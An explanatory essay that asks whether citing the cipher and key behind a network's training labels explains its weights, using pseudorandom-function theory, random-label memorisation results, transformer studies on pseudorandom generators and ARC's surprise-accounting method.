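# Does naming the function that generated the training data explain a network's weights?

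## The question and the ideas it rests on

A neural network trained on a cipher's output is a simple test case for what it means to explain a neural network. An experimenter picks a cipher F and a key k, computes F_k(x) for many inputs x, and trains a network on the pairs (x, F_k(x)). Someone asks why the network's weights are as they are, and the experimenter answers that the data came from this cipher with this key. The answer is true and short, and anyone can check it by running the cipher. Whether it explains the weights is harder to settle, partly because the person asking could want several different things. Little published work addresses this case directly. Most of the relevant work comes from cryptography and from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do.

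The weights are the adjustable numbers in a network, which often has millions of them or more. The network multiplies its input by weights, sums the results, passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, and repeats this layer by layer to produce an output. The loss is a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the labels, which are the right answers supplied with the training data. For yes-or-no labels, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. A network that always answers "fifty-fifty" therefore scores ln 2, about 0.69, per label, and one that is always right and certain scores zero. Gradient descent, the standard way to lower the loss, repeatedly calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the loss and moves all the weights a little in those directions. The seed is a number that fixes the random parts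 of training, mainly the starting weights and the order of the examples.

### Pseudorandom functions, hashes and ciphers

A pseudorandom function is a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983), in *How to Construct Random Functions*, showed how to build such functions from functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. Bogdanov and Rosen's survey, *Pseudorandom Functions*, defines them by two properties. First, anyone who holds the key k can compute F_k(x) quickly. Second, no efficient test can tell F_k, for a randomly drawn key, from a function R drawn uniformly from all functions with the same input and output lengths. More exactly, for any test circuit D of size at most t, which may choose each query based on earlier answers, the probability that D accepts when it queries F_k differs by at most ε from the probability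 that it accepts when it queries R.

The definition covers a family of functions with a secret key and, as Bogdanov and Rosen note, makes no sense for one fixed function. An experimenter who answers by naming the function therefore gives away the key, and the labels stop looking random to the listener.

A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length, and is designed so that nobody can feasibly recover the input from the output. It usually has no key, and its description is public, so its outputs look random only to someone who has not thought to try that hash. A block cipher uses a key to shuffle the set of all blocks of a certain length, and anyone with the key can undo the shuffle. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) works on blocks of 128 bits with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Nobody has proved that AES is pseudorandom. Oregon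 State University's textbook chapter *Pseudorandom Functions* calls its pseudorandomness a conjecture, supported by heavy scrutiny since 1998 and by the fact that the best known attacks barely improve on trying every key.

### A running example

Let F_k be a function that takes a 16-bit input and returns one bit. For example, k could be a 128-bit AES key, and F_k could pad the input with zeros to a full block, encrypt it under k, and return the first bit of the result. There are 2^16 = 65,536 possible inputs, so the full table of one-bit labels fits in 8 kilobytes. In the basic version, the network trains on the whole table. A variant holds out some rows to test the network on inputs it wasn't trained on.

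Cryptographers normally use inputs so long that an attacker can query only a negligible fraction of them, according to Oregon State University. Here the table is small enough for anyone to read every row, so the size of the key space protects the function instead. Bogdanov and Rosen observe that the values of a pseudorandom function, listed in order, form a pseudorandom string. The table should therefore look like 65,536 coin flips to anyone who can't search through 2^128 keys.

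The table is nevertheless very unusual. There are 2^65,536 possible tables, a number with nearly 20,000 digits, and at most 2^128 of them come from this cipher. Almost all the others have no description much shorter than the table itself. This one can be described by the definition of AES, the padding rule and 128 bits of key. Citing the function is attractive as an explanation mostly because this description is so much shorter than the table.

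### Four things the answer might explain

Someone who asks about the weights may want an explanation of the labels, the network's success in predicting them, the mechanism inside the network, or the exact values of the weights. These need to be distinguished because an answer can fully explain one without explaining another. This is a working division for this case, not standard terminology in cryptography or at ARC.

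The cited function fully explains the labels. To see why input 40,000 has the label 1 and not 0, one can run AES on it with the key and read off the bit. The same procedure works for every other row.

The network succeeds when its outputs match the labels. The origin of the labels cannot fully explain that success, because an untrained network given the same table gets about half of it right. Something about the trained weights makes the difference. When the experimenter holds rows back, success on the training rows must also be distinguished from success on the held-out rows, because a network can get every training row right and do no better than chance on the rest.

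The mechanism is the series of steps by which the weights turn an input into an output. Two networks could both reproduce the table without error, one by storing the rows in its weights, the other by carrying out the rounds of AES with k built in. The experimenter's answer would be identical for both, so the questioner couldn't learn from it which of the two networks is being examined.

The exact value of a weight, say 0.0371 rather than 0.0402, depends on the architecture, the optimiser settings and the seed as well as on the data. Part of the reason is symmetry. Renumbering the units in a hidden layer, and moving their incoming and outgoing weights with them, leaves the function the network computes unchanged. A layer of 100 units has about 10^158 such arrangements, and nothing about the cipher makes one more likely than another.

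There is precedent for explaining a network by how it was produced. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They argue that people understand the code far better than the weights, and that knowing the architecture, loss and learning rule is more useful to anyone who wants to change the system. They acknowledge that this knowledge doesn't reveal the mechanism, and that nobody can say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

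Lillicrap and Kording argue that the learning rules can be communicated but the training data cannot, because the data contain the detail of a complicated world that nobody can compress. That reason doesn't apply to data from F_k, which compress to a cipher and a key. If an account of a network's origins can ever explain the network, it should do so here.

### The no-coincidence principle

ARC wants explanations of trained networks for practical reasons. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes a trained network as having a very surprising property, a loss far lower than that of a random network, and ARC wants to know which structural facts about the network produce it. The explanation must be good enough for tasks such as estimating the risk of rare failures, but humans need not be able to read it. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026), the group's executive director,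 adds that someone who understood mechanistically why a model predicts well on its training set could also predict when its accuracy would fail on different inputs. An explanation that only identifies the source of the data would have to be judged by whether it helps with such tasks.

The belief that such explanations exist comes from a principle in the philosophy of mathematics. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, proposes that when an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, mathematicians are confident that each digit turns up a tenth of the time in the decimal expansion of π, though nobody has proved it. Gowers argues that if the digit 7 eventually stopped appearing, there would have to be an explanation, and no one has any idea what it could be. By contrast, the number e^(π√163)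 involves an apparent coincidence that does occur and has a known explanation. It lies within a million-millionth of a whole number because it can be expanded as a series whose first two terms are 640,320³ and 744 and whose other terms are extremely small.

The principle is informal, but ARC has since proposed a precise conjecture about circuits in the same spirit. A note at the top of one posting of *A computational no-coincidence principle* calls belief in that conjecture "partly load-bearing" for ARC's agenda.

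Gowers does not discuss trained networks, but the principle carries over to the running example with some care about where the coincidence lies. It does not lie in the table. The table has about as many ones as zeros and no visible pattern, which is what one would expect of coin flips, and Gowers credits the number theorist Don Zagier with the thought that something which happens just as expected may not demand an explanation. The coincidence is in the match between the network and the table. A network whose answers have nothing to do with the labels should get about 32,768 rows right, give or take a few hundred. The trained network gets all 65,536, which coin flips would manage with probability 2^−65,536. So the principle demands a reason for the network's success, whereas the thing that citing the function explains best is the labels. (ARC's surprise accounting, which scores explanations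 in bits, offers a way to measure how far the one helps with the other.)

Gowers also makes a remark about pseudorandom sequences that closely fits the experimenter's answer. If someone explains how they generated such a sequence, it is easy to check that their method produces it, no matter how hard it would have been to discover the method from the sequence alone.

### The hope of explaining a network while training it

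A reason can exist without anyone being able to find it. Paul Christiano addressed this problem in December 2022 in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*. He argues that, given a formal definition of "explanation" and a procedure that checks explanations, finding one becomes a search problem with a clear objective, much like training. The simplest hope is that explanations are no bigger than the models they explain. For example, an explanation of some behaviour of the language model GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, might need at most that many parameters. If both searches were random or exhaustive, finding the explanation would then take no longer than finding the model. If the search instead improves the model by small random changes, the argument has to hold at each step. A good explanation of the model at step N should need only a change of similar size to the model's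 to explain it at step N + 1. Christiano says that gradient descent is more complicated to analyse, but he thinks it very plausible that the argument extends to it.

He also gives an exception to the claim about size. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, takes perhaps 200 bits to describe, but the explanation of some regularity in it may involve a particular pattern of 250 cells. Such a pattern matters only because it often arises by chance in a large simulation, so a search can find it with no more computation than the simulation uses. The remaining claim is that finding an explanation never takes more computation than finding and running the model. ARC calls this a conjecture and reports no clear counterexample. In 2026 Christiano still describes a similar hope, that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, and puts the odds at "less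 than 50-50".

Cipher data are a natural place to look for problems, for two reasons. First, nothing in them comes from the outside world. A comment under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a LessWrong post, calls explaining purely computational systems a clean subproblem, because a researcher who fails at it cannot excuse the failure by saying that the data just happen to be that way. Second, the data have a very short description, but no efficient search will find it if AES is pseudorandom.

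ARC's posts do not work through this case, but the 2022 argument can be applied to it. Suppose that a good explanation of the network has to include k. This meets the size requirement, because 128 bits is tiny beside any network that could fit the table. Exhaustive search would also find the key sooner than the network, since trying all the keys takes 2^128 attempts, while drawing random networks until one fits all the labels would take something like 2^65,536. But gradient descent can fit a table of this size quickly by adjusting the weights a little at a time, and nothing similar works for the key. A guess at k with one wrong bit produces labels that agree with the true ones about half the time, the same as a guess with sixty wrong bits, so a search that runs alongside training has no way to improve a guess gradually.

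This would be a counterexample to ARC's conjecture only if the explanation needed the key. Gradient descent fitted the table without the key. A network that has only stored the rows may have an explanation that describes the storage without mentioning AES, and a search could perhaps build that explanation row by row during training. Whether F_k belongs in the explanation therefore depends on how training on such data shapes the weights.

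## What training on pseudorandom data leaves in the weights

Training on the output of F_k can end in three ways. The network can memorise its examples, so that its weights store the labels of those rows and nothing that helps with others. It can learn only that the outputs look random, and answer "fifty-fifty" for every row. Or it can learn the function, in which case it also labels unseen rows correctly. This is a working division, but Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, similarly distinguish the information a model holds about a particular dataset from the information it holds about the process that generated the data.

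Testing on held-out rows distinguishes these outcomes. Suppose the experimenter trains on 50,000 of the 65,536 rows and keeps the rest for testing. A network that memorises gets nearly all the training rows right and about half the test rows. A network that has learned only that the labels look random gets about half of both right, with a loss near 0.69. A network that has learned the function gets nearly all of both right. Mixtures also occur, since a network too small to store the whole table may store some rows and predict probabilities near one half for the others.

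### Why examples do not teach a secure function

Bogdanov and Rosen open their survey with a challenge from Alan Turing. He had set up a small program on a Manchester computer that took one sixteen-digit number and returned another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the output for an untried number.

No efficient learner can predict a pseudorandom function's label on a new input much better than by guessing. To see why, suppose an efficient learner studies q examples of F_k and then predicts the label of a new input x*. We can use this learner to build a test for distinguishing F_k from a truly random function R. The test trains the learner on q values of an unknown function, gets its prediction at x*, and accepts if the prediction matches the function's actual value. If the function is R, the label at x* is a coin flip independent of everything the learner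 has seen, so the test accepts half the time. If the function is F_k, the test accepts with probability 1/2 + δ, where δ is the learner's edge over guessing. By definition, an efficient test can accept F_k at most a small ε more often than R, so δ cannot exceed ε. Bogdanov and Rosen present the argument for a learner that is almost always right, but the same calculation covers any edge. For AES, the result depends on the conjecture that the cipher is pseudorandom.

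Goldreich and colleagues defined a "query-and-learn" test in which an algorithm asks for a function's values at inputs of its choice, then picks a new input to be tested on. It receives either the true value there or a random string, with equal probability, and must decide which it has. They proved that a collection of functions withstands every efficient algorithm in this test exactly when it passes all polynomial-time tests of randomness. Being unlearnable in this sense is therefore equivalent to being pseudorandom, and a learner gains nothing by choosing its examples cleverly.

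Kearns and Valiant proved a related limit in learning theory in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*. They showed that learning several classes of Boolean functions is as hard as cracking well-known public-key cryptosystems. This holds whatever form the learner's hypothesis takes, including the weights of a network.

The examples still contain enough information to identify the key. Bogdanov and Rosen note that, in principle, the number of random examples needed is only proportional to the key length. In the running example, a wrong key matches all 200 given labels with probability about 2^−200, so almost certainly only the right key among the 2^128 fits. A learner with unlimited time could try every key and then predict every remaining row, but gradient descent on a network of practical size does far less computation than that search requires.

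The same definition has a further consequence for trained networks, which the work cited above does not draw. Training a network and measuring its final loss, the number of steps it needed or the size of its weights is an efficient test of the function that supplied the labels. If any such measurement were noticeably different for F_k than for R, it would tell them apart, which the definition rules out. To anyone without the key, weights trained on the cipher's table therefore look just like weights trained on coin flips, even when the network trains on all 65,536 rows and no fresh inputs remain. Ordinary training also cannot, except by a negligible chance, write k into the weights in a form that an efficient procedure could read out, because checking that key against the table would expose the cipher.

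### What removes the obstacle

The proof assumes that the learner runs efficiently and sees only input-output pairs. The second assumption fails if the dataset also records intermediate values. AES with a 128-bit key k first combines the input block with k by exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they agree. If the dataset included the block after this step, XORing it with the input would give k from a single example. Each later round ends by XORing in a key derived from k, so the values before and after a round reveal that round's key in much the same way.

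The experimenter could also supply the key. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) considers pairs made of a ciphertext followed by its plaintext. A model with the key among its weights can assign the right probability to every pair, because the ciphertext is uniformly distributed and decryption then gives the plaintext. A good, efficient model therefore exists, but a procedure that found it from samples alone would break the cipher. Similarly, in the running example, an engineer who knows k could set a network's weights by hand so that it runs AES with k built in and fits the table perfectly, but a procedure that found those weights from the table alone would break AES.

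Finally, the function may be weak, meaning that some efficient test can tell it from random. The proof then does not apply, but gradient descent may still fail to learn the function, because small adjustments to the weights will not necessarily find an efficient attack even if one exists.

### Memorising the table

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that networks readily memorise their training data. They trained standard image classifiers with every training label replaced by a random one and the settings unchanged. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, an Inception network with about 1.65 million weights got 100% of the random training labels right and 9.78% of the test labels, where guessing would get 10%. With the true labels, the same network scored 100% on the training set and 85.75%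 on the test set. A plain network with one hidden layer of 512 units fitted 99.34% of the random labels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception model fitted 95.20% of a million random labels from 1,000 classes without retuning. Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor, and networks still fitted the data when noise replaced the photographs.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d input numbers each. In the running example, 2 × 65,536 + 16 = 131,088 weights are enough to fit the cipher's table or any other table of that size. The proof guarantees that suitable weights exist, and the experiments suggest that gradient descent can find them easily when the network is large enough.

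These results contradict the expectation that a model flexible enough to fit noise would do badly on real data. Researchers still discuss why the same networks generalise from true labels, for example in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026). For the cipher, a perfect fit to the training rows is no evidence that a network has learned anything about the process behind the labels.

Training on cipher output differs little from training on random labels. If networks fitted a cipher's labels noticeably more or less easily than coin flips, training would be an attack on the cipher, because it would distinguish the cipher's output from random data. Computers also often use ciphers to make their "random" numbers. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that JAX, a widely used machine-learning library, generates random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and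 so on with the block cipher Threefish, using the seed as the key. A random-label experiment that draws its labels this way is already an experiment on cipher output, and the experimenter could name the function that generated the labels.

Morris and colleagues later measured how much networks can store by training GPT-style transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on sequences of uniformly random tokens, the units such models read and write. These sequences contain no general pattern to learn, so any improvement on them had to come from storage. The amount stored rose with dataset size and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a lower figure, about 0.8 bits per parameter, for much smaller transformers trained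 on random inputs and targets. At these rates, the table of 65,536 bits would need somewhere between 20,000 and 80,000 parameters, though this estimate is rough because the architectures and tasks differ.

The weights of a network that has memorised its labels also contain things unrelated to those labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes image networks trained first on random labels and then on new images with real ones. The first stage sometimes helped the second because the networks had learned properties of the images themselves, and sometimes hurt it because their later layers had become too specialised. Naming the source of the labels would explain neither the learned image properties nor the specialisation.

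When a network has memorised its table of training inputs and labels, the function that generated the labels explains which labels it stores, but not why it fits them. The network would have fitted labels chosen by coin flips just as well, and a plain list of the labels would explain the fit as well as the function does.

### Learning only that the outputs look random

A network can memorise its training examples if they repeat and it has enough capacity to store them. But storing old tables is useless if the experimenter keeps drawing new keys, trains the network on one table after another, and tests it on tables from keys not used in training. Fortnow's main theorem describes the best an efficient model can do in this setting.

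The theorem concerns strings of n bits. Let D be the distribution of strings that a cryptographic pseudorandom generator produces by stretching a short random seed to n bits. Let U be the uniform distribution over all 2^n strings, and let µ be the distribution that the trained model assigns to strings. Fortnow requires that polynomial-size circuits can compute µ, with the trained weights built in as constants. He also requires that µ give every string a probability of at least 2^(−n^c), for some constant c. Language models meet this condition under mild assumptions because softmax, the function that turns their scores into probabilities, never produces an exact zero.

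The measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(D‖µ), the average number of extra bits needed to encode a string from D with a code built for µ instead of D. Minimising it is equivalent to minimising the usual training loss. D and U are far apart by this measure, since KL(D‖U) equals n minus the length of the seed. In the running example, the string is the table and the seed is the key, so the divergence is 65,536 − 128 = 65,408 bits. A model that captured D would save all of these bits compared with using U.

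Fortnow proves that an efficient model cannot capture D, the distribution of the generator's output. If an efficient model µ fits D at least as well as the uniform distribution U does, so that KL(D‖µ) ≤ KL(D‖U), then KL(U‖µ) is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every c. Any such model is therefore almost identical to the uniform distribution.

The proof looks at the number of extra bits that µ spends on a string x compared with the uniform code:

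f(x) = log₂(1/µ(x)) − n

The average of f over uniformly random strings is KL(U‖µ), which is never negative. Its average over the generator's output is KL(D‖µ) − KL(D‖U), which by assumption is at most zero. f is easy to compute and stays within polynomial bounds, so if the two averages differed noticeably, an algorithm that accepted each x with probability proportional to log₂(1/µ(x)) would tell D from U, and the generator would not be secure. The averages are therefore nearly equal, and since one is at least zero and the other at most zero, both must be close to zero. Fortnow also shows that without the lower limit on probabilities, µ still gives every set of strings almost the same probability as U does.

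The theorem does not rule out memorising a single table. With one fixed key, the data contain only one string, and a model with 65,536 bits of storage can assign that string probability 1. The theorem also does not cover models that do worse than coin flips, such as a network that has memorised old tables and whose confident answers on new tables are wrong half the time.

Finzi and colleagues prove a similar result about the size of the model. Among programs that run within a time limit, they take the one that minimizes the sum of its own length and the expected length of the data encoded with it. They call this program's length the data's epiplexity, and intend it to measure how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn. For n bits of output from a secure generator, the encoded data take up at least n − 2 − nε bits and the program at most a constant plus nε, where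 ε is the largest advantage an efficient test can have in telling the output from random bits. The best efficient program is therefore barely longer than one that describes coin flips, even though the generator is a short program. An observer with unlimited time could instead describe the data with the generator and its seed.

Finzi and colleagues also tested rule 30, which has no secret key. It is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each turn on or off at every step depending on their own state and that of their two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row 48 steps after a random starting state, using a dataset of 100 million tokens. The loss did not improve on rule 30, but the models quickly learned rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, and kept improving on rule 54, which mixes order with disorder. Nobody has proved that rule 30 is pseudorandom,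 so the failure is evidence about training and does not follow from the theorems. The number of steps seems to matter. In a separate experiment with eight steps of rule 30, a transformer predicted the result from the starting state as well as is possible, and only recovering the starting state from the result was difficult.

Networks can also end up in this state because they lack room or training time. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studies adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a language model and trained while its original weights stay fixed. Each random sequence contained 704 bits of information. With the largest dataset on Qwen2.5-0.5B, training reduced the number of bits needed to encode unseen random sequences from 1,068 to about 840. But within 16,000 steps, none of the training sequences fell below 704 bits, as they would have if the adapter had stored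 them. The adapter had learned roughly what random tokens look like but had not measurably stored any sequence.

The cited function has very little to explain here, because the network predicts no better than chance. The function's security does explain why training stalled, but that explanation uses only the fact that F_k is pseudorandom. Training on any other secure function, or on actual coin flips, would have led to the same kind of weights, so the name of the cipher and the value of the key add nothing to the explanation.

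### Learning the function

A network can learn a function whose outputs look patternless if the function is weak in a way that gradient descent can exploit. Sparse parities are the simplest example. The label is the XOR of s bits out of n, and the learner does not know which ones. A wrong guess at the set agrees with the true labels on exactly half of all inputs, however many bits it has right, much as a wrong AES key does. But sparse parities are not secure, because each example gives one linear equation about the hidden set, and slightly more than n random examples are usually enough to solve for it by elimination.

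Gradient descent doesn't use elimination, but it can learn small cases. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained several kinds of networks on sparse parities and found long plateaus followed by sudden success. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to s, so it rises steeply with the number of hidden bits. The weights on the relevant bits grew gradually while the loss barely moved, which showed that the networks were not finding the right set by luck. A secure cipher has to prevent every efficient learner from making this kind of partial progress.

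Linear congruential generators, an old and fast family of random-number generators, produce output with even more detectable structure. They multiply the previous number by a, add c and keep the remainder after division by m, so x_{t+1} = (a·x_t + c) mod m. When m is a power of two and the sequence runs through all m values before repeating, the lowest binary digit alternates, the next repeats every four numbers, the next every eight, and so on. A network that has found only the pattern in the lowest digits already predicts better than chance and can improve from there.

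Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers to predict the next number in such sequences. They tested the networks on values of a and c that never appeared in training, so a network had to infer each generator from the numbers it was given. For m = 2,048, a transformer with one layer and a single attention head, the component that draws information from earlier tokens, was enough. Two-layer transformers reached 100% test accuracy with moduli up to 2^32, after training on sequences from 1,024 values of a and 1,024 of c. A harder version, in which the test modulus was also new, needed at least three layers. A six-layer network handled moduli up to 2^16 in that version, with 60% accuracy as the threshold for success. Early in training, the networks learned to predict sequences that repeated within the context window, which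 they could do by copying. Later, they abruptly learned to predict sequences that required the rule.

Permuted congruential generators are harder to predict. They update a hidden state with the same linear rule, but scramble the state with shifts, XORs and rotations and output only part of the result. NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, uses one by default. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained transformers on several variants, again testing on new values of a and c. With a 16-bit state and 8-bit outputs, networks trained on one variant came close to 100% accuracy after seeing 128 numbers of a test sequence. A single network trained on all the variants passed 90% after 512 numbers. Even when an unscrambled generator with a 16-bit state output only the top bit of each number, a network predicted the 256th bit with 95% accuracy.

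The amount of data a network needs grows quickly with the size of the generator's state. Tao and Barkeshli varied the modulus m from 2^14 to 2^22 and found that a network needs to see about ½√m numbers to pass 90% accuracy, which is 128 for m = 2^16 and 1,024 for m = 2^22. The training data grew from about 540 million tokens to 5.4 billion. At m = 2^20, a network trained from scratch predicted the 640th number with only 4% accuracy after 75,000 steps, and the researchers succeeded by starting from a network already trained on a smaller modulus. NumPy's default generator has a 128-bit state, and if the same trend held that far, a network would need to see 2^63 numbers. That generator is still not secure, because an earlier attack that Tao and Barkeshli cite recovers its state from 64 outputs in at most 20,000 hours of processor time when the attacker knows the multiplier. They leave cryptographically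 secure generators to future work.

The amount of training data affects whether a network memorises sequences or learns the rule. When Tao and Barkeshli trained on more combinations of a and c, accuracy on the training sequences fell at early positions, where a network can do well only by recognising a sequence it has memorised. Accuracy on new sequences rose at later positions, where the rule helps.

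When a network has learned the function, naming the function helps explain the network's success. The network predicts new sequences correctly because its outputs follow the same rule as the data, and anyone who knows the rule can work out the right answer for untried inputs. In these experiments, the relevant function is the whole family of generators, because the network infers a and c anew from each test sequence.

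But knowing the function still leads to some wrong predictions about the network's behaviour. If a linear congruential generator runs through all m values, and m is a known power of two, three consecutive numbers determine a and c, because the first difference is odd and so has an inverse modulo m. Tao and colleagues found that the count a network needs for full accuracy instead grows roughly as the fourth root of m, whereas someone who knew only the generating function might expect a network that had learned it to be right from the fourth number on. In the one-layer network for m = 2,048, accuracy climbed in jumps at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, as more binary digits became predictable. Those jumps come from the network's method, which Tao and colleagues partly traced in its weights and which differs from the one in the generator's definition.

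## How much surprise the cited function removes

Hearing that the labels came from F_k may make a trained network seem less mysterious, and ARC has a method that can measure by how much. Jacob Hilton, a researcher there, described it in June 2024 in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. Surprise accounting scores an explanation in bits, where an event of probability 2^−b carries b bits of surprise. One coin landing heads carries one bit, and ten coins all landing heads carry ten. The score is a sum:

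total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation is the number of times it relies on something that just happened to hold, which ARC also describes as its number of free parameters. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the phenomenon remains to someone who accepts the explanation. A lower sum of the two is better. A vague remark adds few bits but leaves the phenomenon about as surprising as before. Listing every observed case leaves no surprise but adds as many bits as it removes.

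The idea has a parallel in proofs about neural networks. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others proved lower limits on the accuracy of a small transformer. The proof that checked every possible input gave the tightest limit but was very long, while proofs that used more of the network's structure were shorter but gave looser limits. The surprise of an explanation corresponds to the length of a proof, and the surprise that remains corresponds to the looseness of the limit. Both kinds of surprise are measured in bits, so one can add them. An explanation in this sense need not be a proof, and it may treat two parts of a network as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

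### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves take the same inputs and feed a final OR gate. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. With no explanation, each TRUE carries one bit of surprise, like the result of a fair coin flip, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

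The simplest explanation is that the final gate is an OR. Stating this takes one bit, because the gate could as easily have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each TRUE now carries log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits of surprise. The total falls to 1 + 256 × 0.415, or about 107.25 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each position in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the layer nearest the inputs, exactly one position of each pair has a NOT gate. In later layers, either both have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, so the pattern carries 15 bits of surprise. The pattern makes the two inputs of the final gate slightly more likely to differ, which raises the chance of TRUE to 0.78125 and lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit, to 107.17 bits.

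Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This adds seven bits, one for each pair of gates. This pattern and the pattern of NOT gates make the bottom half the exact negation of the top half. Since either a statement or its negation is true, the final OR gate always outputs TRUE. No surprise remains, and the total is 1 + 15 + 7 = 23 bits.

The 23 bits measure how unlikely the pattern would be in a random circuit, not how long it takes to state. "The bottom half negates the top half" is a short sentence, but in a random circuit each of the 22 pairs would have to fit that pattern separately.

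### When an explanation is complete

An investigator needs to know when to stop looking for a lower total, so ARC compares the total with the amount of optimisation that produced the phenomenon. *Measuring Optimization Power* counts optimisation in bits by taking the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the actual one, then the base-two logarithm of its reciprocal. If only one in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good, that represents ten bits of optimisation. In *AlgZoo*, a 2026 post about very small networks that are still hard to explain, ARC says it fully understands a model when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it.

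The Boolean circuit passes this test. Hilton chose the top half at random, copied and negated it to make the bottom half, and joined the halves with an OR gate. These steps fixed 23 yes-or-no choices, the same number as the total surprise, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

The test has a simple justification when all the probabilities come from a single distribution over circuits. Let E be the phenomenon and A the facts that the explanation relies on. The surprise of the explanation is −log₂ P(A), and the surprise given the explanation is −log₂ P(E | A). Their sum is −log₂ P(A and E), which cannot be less than −log₂ P(E). This lower bound is the number of bits of optimisation, since it measures how rarely a random circuit does as well. The total surprise for a true explanation can therefore equal the number of bits of optimisation but cannot be lower.

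The unexplained circuit scored 256 bits because treating its outputs as independent coin flips greatly underestimates how many circuits always output TRUE. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, a post by a former critic of ARC's programme, describes explanations as accounting for this gap between circuits and functions. For example, if an output bit depends on only three of a circuit's many inputs, the chance that it is always zero is 1 in 2^8, however many other inputs there are. The chance would be far smaller for a random function of all the inputs.

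For neural networks, the explanation usually relies on checks of the weights. ARC counts one bit for checking the sign of a weight and about 11 bits for checking that two coefficients agree to within one part in 2^11. Steps that do not depend on the weights' values, such as rewriting the network in an equivalent form, add no bits. The number of bits needed to store the weights is an upper limit on the bits of optimisation. ARC now focuses less on full understanding in this sense than on how accurately it can estimate a network's behaviour in a given amount of computing time.

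### The bit counts for the cipher network

ARC has not published such a calculation for a network trained on a cipher, but its rules also apply to the running example. The phenomenon to explain is that the network labels all 65,536 rows correctly. With no explanation, each correct label carries one bit of surprise, like the result of a coin flip, for a total of 65,536 bits.

Now the experimenter names F_k. Suppose that describing AES, the padding rule and the choice of output bit takes 2,000 bits, though the conclusions do not depend much on this figure. The key takes another 128, so the explanation is 2,128 bits long. It removes no surprise. The listener can now compute every label but has learned nothing about the weights, and so still has no reason to expect the network's output on any row to match the label more than half the time. The total rises to 67,664 bits.

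Naming F_k does not reduce the total, whether or not we count the 2,128 bits needed to name it. Counting them may seem unfair, since the labels were already part of the question. If the question is why the network agrees with F_k, then naming F_k adds no bits and the total stays at 65,536.

To reduce the surprise, the listener needs to know what the weights do. Suppose an engineer has built the network to run AES with the key k inside it, and an investigator can establish this with checks on the weights that take m bits. The network then matches the cipher on every row without further coincidence, because both carry out the same steps. The total is at most 2,128 + m bits, and may be less because the checks could already reveal the key, which should count only once.

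This beats having no explanation if m is below 63,408, but m might be higher than that even for a network that really runs AES. A logic circuit for AES has tens of thousands of gates. If the network used one unit for each of 25,000 gates, and each unit took three bits to check, m would be 75,000 and the total could reach 77,128. AES repeats the same operations in every round, but this lowers m very little, because in a random network each copy would have to come out right separately. ARC also expects explanations to be large in general, and its *Competing with sampling* says that an explanation could be as large as the network itself.

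Strangely, a correct account of the mechanism scores worse than no account at all, because the table is small. On these figures, a random network is more likely to match 65,536 labels by luck than to contain a working copy of AES. Finding AES in the weights therefore replaces one coincidence with a less likely one, and explaining that would require citing the engineer.

Longer inputs change the result. With 32-bit inputs there are 4,294,967,296 rows, and an unexplained perfect match carries that many bits of surprise. The mechanism takes about as many bits as before, because F_k pads every input to 128 bits and runs the same circuit. If m is still 75,000, the explanation leaves less than one part in 55,000 of the original surprise. Even with 17-bit inputs, the explanation would reduce the surprise, since the table would have 131,072 rows.

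| Explanation of a perfect match | 16-bit inputs | 32-bit inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65,536 bits | 4,294,967,296 bits |
| Naming F_k | 67,664 bits | 4,294,969,424 bits |
| Naming F_k and giving a mechanism that costs m bits | at most 2,128 + m bits | at most 2,128 + m bits |

The same reasoning applies to transformers that have learned a weak generator. A researcher can test such a network on far more sequences than its weights could store. Each correct prediction adds to the unexplained surprise, but the description of the mechanism stays the same length, so after enough tests, describing the mechanism gives a lower total than leaving the surprise unexplained.

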